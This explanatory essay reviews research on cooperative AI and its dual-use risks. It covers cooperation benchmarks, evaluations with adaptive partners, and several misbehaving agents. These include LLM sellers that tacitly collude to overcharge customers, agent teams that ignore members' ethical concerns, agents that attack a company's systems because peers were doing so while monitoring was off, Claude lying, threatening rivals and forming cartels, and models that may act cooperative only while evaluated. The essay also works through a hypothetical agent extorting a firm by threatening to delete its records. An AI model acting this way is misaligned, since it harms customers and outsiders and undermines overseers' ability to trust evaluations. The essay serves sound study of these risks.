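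Trivedi and colleagues make a deeper objection, which is that cooperation is a process of settling on equilibria and not a task with a solution. On that view, a test that marks some actions as cooperative skips the hard part, where the parties work out what a good arrangement would be. This is a fair criticism of the scoring, but tests still need some standard. Designers could at least have several groups with different interests mark the same scenarios, and report how much the rankings change.

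### Ability or willingness

A low score may mean that an agent can't cooperate or that it isn't inclined to. Wu and colleagues' filter separates skill at the task from skill in the team, but not skill in the team from inclination. They also checked whether models had noticed the problem before failing. In 45% of 5,094 failed runs, the model had already named, questioned or resisted the problem, and for the leading models the figure was 62%. Those models evidently understood the situation, but they may have lacked the skill to hold their position or been inclined to please.

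*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) treats willingness to cooperate as a separate quantity. Its scale runs from −3, for an agent that refuses to work with others, to +3, for one that cooperates far too readily. An agent near 0 has a weak bias that a moderate incentive can override. At −2 or +2, only very high stakes can override the bias, and at −3 or +3 nothing can. Each task has a range of levels at which an agent with no other weaknesses would succeed at least half the time. More cooperation is therefore not always better. For example, a model that accepts every pushy teammate's offer would be too high on the scale for the camping task.

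The scale also suggests a way to tell inability from inclination. Testers could raise the stakes, or tell the model plainly to hold out for the best deal. If it then succeeds, it already had the ability. Failure would be harder to interpret, because a very strong inclination looks the same as inability.

Capable agents may also recognise a test. Wu and colleagues did not test people on their benchmark, partly because a person would know that the conflict was only a test and how to get the best score. A model could know this too. Trivedi and colleagues warn that a sufficiently capable model may present itself as cooperative during evaluation and behave differently once in use.

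### Tests whose partners adapt

In all these tests, the other players can respond during a conversation, but they don't change their strategies based on how the agent behaved in earlier encounters. Trivedi and colleagues describe an evaluation as a distribution *D* of interactions paired with a rule that scores the agent's behaviour. The evaluation is static if *D* stays the same whatever the agent's policy π, and adding more scenarios doesn't change that. In a dynamic evaluation, *D* depends on π because the partners learn from what the agent does and change their own policies.

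The trading agent's strategy of squeezing its partners as hard as possible would rank above fair dealing on a static test, but below it on a test in which 60% of the trade disappeared in response.

But a test with more loyal partners, where only 20% of the trade disappeared, would put full squeeze first again. Two laboratories that each built a dynamic test could therefore rank the same agents in opposite orders, and both be right about their own partners. For a score to be comparable, Trivedi and colleagues argue, testers have to specify several things:

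- How the partners learn. They have to adapt strategically, by a stated rule, in a way that resembles the people or systems the agent will meet.
- How far the partners reason about the agent's reasoning about them. This could continue for ever, so the testers have to stop somewhere.
- Which kind of equilibrium they are measuring. Scores may differ between a group that is still adjusting and one that has settled down.
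- How to compare runs, agents and groups of partners. One score from one group is only a demonstration.

They find that no existing method meets all of these requirements together. They list several possible approaches, each with its own doubt about realism:

| Method | What changes in response to the agent | What could make it misleading |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated societies, such as Melting Pot and Concordia | Simulated agents, if they keep learning | Real populations may respond differently |
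| Repeated sessions with people | Participants who return after a break | The period may be too short for people's habits to change |
| Adaptive attacks | An adversary that learns from each attempt | Real attackers may be unlike it |
| Prediction markets and similar signals | Outcomes that depend on the agent's output | Participants may have different incentives from those in real use |
| Reweighted records of past use | Nothing yet, because methods for strategic partners don't exist | The records may not resemble conditions under the new agent |

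Reinforcement learning researchers have begun to test agents with partners that adapt. *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) still uses partners that never learn, in a version of the cooking game Overcooked, and names adaptive partners as a next step. *NestRL* (2026) trains an agent to work with partners that adapt to it, which limits the chain of reasoning to two levels. It then tests the agent with adaptive partners it never met in training.

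Those partners differ from the training partners only in their random seeds. Hu and colleagues' Hanabi experiment suggests that this is a weak test of cooperating with strangers, since a bot that did well with such partners did much worse with people.

Cost is another obstacle. *Single-Agent Scaling Fails Multi-Agent Intelligence* notes that developers of large models prefer question-and-answer tests, which take one pass and give a simple accuracy figure. Interactive tests need many steps and repeated trials. Running one model through Wu and colleagues' benchmark cost between $1.80 and $662, excluding the partners and judges, even though the partners didn't learn.

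A workable compromise would be to publish a fixed starting population and learning rule, reset both for each agent, and report the average over many runs. Agents would then face partners that react to them, and laboratories could compare results. The scores would hold only for partners that learn by that rule, so testers would need several rules, including some fitted to records of how people adjust to AI systems over months.

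## When the ability to cooperate does harm

A group can cooperate perfectly and leave everyone outside it worse off. If two sellers agree to raise their prices, both do better and neither does worse, so between them they have found a joint gain, though their customers pay for it. Dafoe and colleagues end *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* with three dangers of this kind:

- Cooperation can exclude people. Cryptocurrencies and the ratings on illegal online markets help criminals to trust one another, at everyone else's expense.
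- The skills that help people cooperate also help them coerce. Someone who understands what a partner needs also knows where that partner is vulnerable.
- Cooperation is hard to learn apart from punishment and rivalry. A contract works because each party accepts a penalty for breaking it, and competition between groups has been a major reason for people to cooperate within them.

### Promises and threats

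Commitment is the clearest example of how one skill can serve both purposes. Suppose a software agent offers to do a job that is worth 10 to a customer and costs the agent 1, and it asks for 4 in advance. Once paid, the agent would save 1 by not doing the job, so a customer who can't make it keep its promise won't pay.

Now suppose the same agent has access to a firm's records, which are worth 10 to the firm, and threatens to delete them unless the firm pays 4. Deleting them would cost the agent 1 and earn it nothing, so the firm can ignore the threat. A reliable way for the agent to bind itself changes both cases:

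| | Agent can't bind itself | Agent can bind itself |
|---|---|---|
| Promise to do the job | No deal, 0 for both | Agent gains 3, customer gains 6 |
| Threat to delete the records | Firm ignores it, 0 for both | Agent gains 4, firm loses 4 |

The promise creates 9 in new value, while the threat only moves 4 from one side to the other. If the firm has committed to never paying, the agent deletes the records and together they lose 11.

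### Pricing programs that learn to collude

The best evidence of harmful cooperation between machines comes from markets. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) tested whether simple learning programs would come to overcharge without being told to.

Two simulated firms sell similar products that cost 1 to make, and in each period both set a price at the same moment. Out of 100 potential customers, a firm that charges *p*₁ while its rival charges *p*₂ sells to

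100 × *e*^(4(2 − *p*₁)) / [*e*^(4(2 − *p*₁)) + *e*^(4(2 − *p*₂)) + 1]

The 1 in the denominator stands for customers who buy nothing. The competitive price is the single-period equilibrium, and the monopoly price is what one owner of both firms would charge. The table also shows the customers' surplus, which is roughly how much more they would have been willing to pay, and which in this model equals 25 times the natural logarithm of the denominator.

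| Both firms charge | Profit of each firm | Customers' surplus |
|---|---|---|
| 1.47 (competitive) | 22 | 72 |
| 1.78 (the commonest shared price in the experiment) | 32 | 44 |
| 1.92 (monopoly) | 34 | 33 |

At 1.78 the two firms gain 20 between them and their customers lose 28.

The programs used Q-learning, a basic form of reinforcement learning. Each program stored only the last period's two prices. With 15 possible prices, there were 225 situations and 3,375 combinations of situation and price, and the program estimated the long-run earnings of each combination. After every period, it moved the estimate for the combination it had just used towards the profit it had made plus 0.95 times the highest estimate for the new situation. It chose prices at random at first, and later mostly chose the one with the highest estimate. The programs could not communicate.

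In 1,000 sessions for each setting, the pricing programs ended up with 70 to 90% of the extra profit that a monopoly would bring. High prices don't prove collusion, since the programs might have missed a profitable price cut. The researchers tested this by forcing one program to cut its price for a single period. If it drops from 1.78 to 1.58, it earns 35 in that period instead of 32. Its rival then cuts to about 1.55, the first program does the same, and both earn about 25. Prices usually recover within five to seven periods. Such cuts lost money overall in more than 95% of cases.

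Programs without memory, which couldn't punish a price cut, charged close to the competitive price, as did programs that gave little weight to future profit. Memory and patience also make cooperation possible in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where they help the players, but in this market they hurt customers.

Adding competitors weakened the effect but did not remove it. Two firms captured 85% of the extra profit a monopoly would earn, three captured 64%, and four captured 56%. The programs' slow learning was a bigger reason for doubt. With average settings, they needed 850,000 periods to settle, or 97 years if prices changed every hour.

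### Language models as sellers

Language models don't need that training. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put two copies of GPT-4 into nearly the same market for 300 periods. Each copy saw prices and its own sales from the last 100 periods, and left notes for its next turn. The copies were told to maximise long-run profit, and were told nothing about colluding or whether the rival was a machine.

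Fish and colleagues ran 21 trials with each of two versions of the instructions. In one, they repeated that the agent should not undermine profitability. In the other, they noted that pricing below the competitor usually leads to more sales. Sellers given the second version charged 1.69 on average over the last 50 periods and earned 28.6 each, well above the competitive profit of 22.3. Sellers given the first version charged more, sometimes above the monopoly price, and earned close to monopoly profits.

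The result still held in February 2026, when the researchers gave the profitability wording to GPT-5.2 and it charged 1.79 on average and earned 27.2. Telling GPT-4 that early profit is better than late profit, which should encourage price cuts, left its average price almost unchanged.

The sellers wrote down their plans, so the researchers could test whether the aim of avoiding a price war raised prices. They rewound the simulations to an early period, replaced a seller's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and let it set its price again. Across 3,024 such trials, prices rose by 0.039 on average. Sentences about undercutting the competitor lowered prices by 0.038. Both effects are small compared with the 0.45 gap between the competitive and monopoly prices, so the aim of avoiding a price war explains only part of the overcharging.

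The evidence of punishment is also weaker than in Calvano and colleagues' experiment, where programs typically responded to a price cut of 0.20 with one of 0.23. With the profitability wording, a language model cut its price by only about 0.01 in the period after a rival cut by 0.10, and with the other wording the response was smaller still. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because Calvano and colleagues' comes from a forced cut and the others from ordinary fluctuations. Some of the language models' high prices may come from caution, which a bolder rival could exploit. When Fish and colleagues gave the two sellers different wordings, the one whose wording mentioned undercutting earned more. But two sellers with that wording still charged more than the competitive price, so competition over wording would not bring prices down to that level.

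Customers pay the same price whether caution or collusion causes it. The law may treat the two cases differently, because competition policy usually targets explicit agreements and these sellers made none. Asking the software doesn't help much either, since ChatGPT's reply to the researchers was that it would not help them collude.

Two sellers in a fixed market are very different from a real industry, where new firms can enter. *Institutional AI* (2026) reviews other settings. In one, firms run by language models divided several markets among themselves without exchanging messages. In another, shopping platforms and sellers separately learned strategies that together exploited the biases of customers' AI shopping agents. Giving customers their own agents may therefore not protect them if those agents are easier to fool.

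### Organisations of agents that behave worse than their members

Harm to outsiders can also come from a team with one owner. Shen and colleagues gave 12 tasks to single agents and to organisations of agents built on the same model. In ten of the tasks, based on cases that US federal agencies had brought against companies, an AI consultancy had to write a business proposal. One client was a regional bank that wanted higher profits, which a real lender had pursued through discriminatory loans. The other two were to write software that recommends news, where false stories draw more views, and software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, where treatment costs eight times as much as discharge.

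Organisations built on Claude Opus 4.1 scored higher than single agents on business goals and lower on ethics. For the proposals, the ethics score measured how well they fitted the principles Anthropic trains Claude to follow. A language model graded the proposals, but human raters who didn't know who had written them also found the gap, giving the organisations' proposals 0.38 and the single agents' 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1. Single agents refused more often, and a refusal counted as perfectly ethical, but this explained only about 22% of the difference.

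Part of the cause was the division of labour. An agent that only had to forecast revenue rarely thought about who would be harmed, while a single agent saw the whole problem. When some members of the consultancy raised concerns, the others ignored their emails, then stopped writing to them and kept working together smoothly without them.

The gap depends heavily on the model. The table shows how far organisations were ahead of (+) or behind (−) single agents:

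| Task | Business, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | +0.55 | +0.06 | −0.48 | −0.05 |
| Sepsis treatment | +0.16 | +0.01 | −0.15 | −0.01 |
| News recommendations | +0.09 | +0.10 | −0.14 | −0.14 |

With the newer model, the ethical gap nearly closed in two of the three settings, and the organisations' business advantage disappeared too. That suggests organisations built on the older model did better business largely because they did things a single agent would not. The two GPT models showed little or no consistent gap, and with GPT-5-mini the single agents were more effective, because the organisations kept failing at basic tasks such as formatting an email. The study shows that agents can behave less ethically in a team than alone, and that better training of the individual model sometimes prevents this.

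### Agents that copy one another

In one of the software runs, an agent proposed a test that rewarded spreading misinformation and asked another agent to approve it. The second agent had written a more balanced program, but approved the test without comment. Other reviewers mostly ran the existing checks and gave their approval.

Anderson's review of recent incidents describes a more serious case of going along with others. During a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's agents attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Some of them reasoned that they should continue because their peers were doing it. It is hard to tell how much this reasoning mattered, because OpenAI was using models that refused less and had switched off its monitoring for the tests.

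Copying matters because it removes the check that agents would otherwise provide on one another. Suppose 100 agents each go wrong 1% of the time. If they fail independently, about one is failing at any moment and the other 99 could notice. If they all follow the same cue, they all fail together 1% of the time, and no working agent is left to report it. Testing agents one at a time would not distinguish the two groups, because the average failure rate is the same. Anderson therefore recommends that monitors run on a different model from the agents they watch, preferably one from a different family. He also cites a 2026 study by Papadopoulos and colleagues, which found that the spread of bad behaviour between agents is currently easy to limit, although he suspects that realistic spread is hard to simulate.

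*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts the dangers of interacting agents into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. A remedy for one can worsen another, because an agent that gives way easily avoids conflict but is also easy to recruit into collusion. Training seems to run into this problem. OpenAI believes that training agents to work under a coordinating agent made them more likely to defer to others. Competitive training has gone wrong in the opposite direction. In a simulated contest between vending-machine businesses, Claude lied, threatened rivals and formed cartels. Anthropic traced this to training in running a business and in resisting hostile agents, and the behaviour disappeared when it left that training out of Opus 4.8.

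This gives some support to Dafoe and colleagues' worry that cooperation is hard to learn apart from competition. It isn't conclusive, because Anthropic removed two kinds of training at the same time, and a better-designed contest might teach resistance without leading to the cartels.

### Differential progress

The field responds to these dangers with differential progress, which means advancing abilities that raise joint welfare faster than abilities that are equally useful for harm. The Cooperative AI Foundation adopted this as a principle for choosing what to fund. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) supports cooperative AI on a similar condition, that agents get better at finding mutual gains with little side effect on general AI capabilities.

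Dafoe and colleagues also hypothesize, more optimistically, that large and widely shared gains in cooperative skill will usually do more good than harm. Cooperation by definition benefits those who take part, so harm to outsiders has to be large to outweigh that benefit. They add that gains in coercive skill tend to cancel out when everyone gets them, much as two chess players who train equally hard stay evenly matched. They also note that larger cooperative groups have tended to win out over smaller parasitic ones, from the first multicellular organisms to modern states.

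The pricing experiment is a counterexample to the first argument, since the customers lost 28 and the firms gained 20. The hypothesis does include the condition "widely shared", and customers who could bargain as a group might have resisted. The cancelling argument works for threats that only transfer money. It fails in the deleted-records example, where both sides had learned to bind themselves and lost 11 as a result. Deterrence may prevent such outcomes most of the time, but it relies on each side knowing what the other has committed to. The historical argument is the weakest, because larger states have also fought larger wars.

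### Telling a safe ability from a dual-use one

A funder could begin with two questions about any proposed ability. Can someone use it on a person who hasn't agreed to it? Can those who do agree use it against everybody else? Dafoe and colleagues suggest several abilities that might favour cooperation over coercion, such as contracts that bind all sides and talk that the listener is free to ignore. They do quite well on the first question and badly on the second:

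| Ability | Use against a partner | Use against outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Binding oneself alone | Makes threats believable | A cartel member can vow to punish price cuts |
| Contracts that every party must sign | Difficult, since a victim would not sign | Sellers can sign a price agreement |
| Talk that the listener may ignore | Limited to deception | Sellers can agree on prices |
| Ratings of past conduct | A customer can demand money for a good review | Criminals can find reliable partners |

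Any of these abilities can harm outsiders. Whether a contract does good depends on who signs it and whom it harms, which is why competition law forbids some agreements and enforces others. A funder therefore has to judge where an ability will be used as well as the ability itself. It might support a tool that helps neighbours share a water supply but reject the same tool for rival petrol stations, which could use it to fix prices.

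More directly, researchers could train agents in a cooperative skill and test them before and after, both on tasks that reward joint gains and on tasks that reward threats, deception or overcharging. Suppose the cooperative score rises from 40 to 70 and the coercive score from 30 to 40. This counts as differential progress, because cooperative skill has grown three times as much. But researchers would also need to estimate how much good or harm each skill does. If a point of coercive skill does four times as much harm as a point of cooperative skill does good, the added harm outweighs the added good by 40 to 30.

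Such a test should also separate ability from inclination, as the Cooperative AI Foundation's guidance to applicants does. An agent that knows how to threaten but never does is less dangerous, provided its restraint holds. That restraint may depend on the instructions, since a sentence or two in them changed how much Fish and colleagues' sellers overcharged. Testers would have to vary the wording before trusting a low score.

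The foundation has wanted this kind of measurement for years. Its *New Directions in Cooperative AI* (2022) seminars included a talk on the motivation for differential progress and how to measure it. In 2025 it listed a grant of 639,830 Swedish kronor to Sophia Hatz of Uppsala University to develop practical measures of AI systems' coercive abilities. The lack of basic measures suggests that funders were sorting projects mostly by judgement, at least until then.

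The experiments that come closest to testing whether cooperative skill can be advanced separately are not encouraging. Weis and colleagues' agents learned to cooperate only after learning to extort each other, so in that case funding the development of cooperation would also have meant funding the development of extortion.

*Three things that confused me as a beginner*, a forum post by a member of the foundation's staff, offers a different defence. It accepts that many of these abilities also serve deception and extortion, but argues that other developers are building them anyway, so cooperative AI should study them and steer their development. This reasonably answers the charge that the field creates the danger. It also weakens the case for funding general skills in understanding and persuasion, because work that companies will do regardless fails the foundation's own test of neglectedness.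 Better targets are things companies have little reason to pay for, such as ways to detect collusion against their customers. The foundation's 2026 funding call leans that way, with priorities that include monitoring populations of deployed agents and stress-testing the systems agents use for identity, reputation and commitment.
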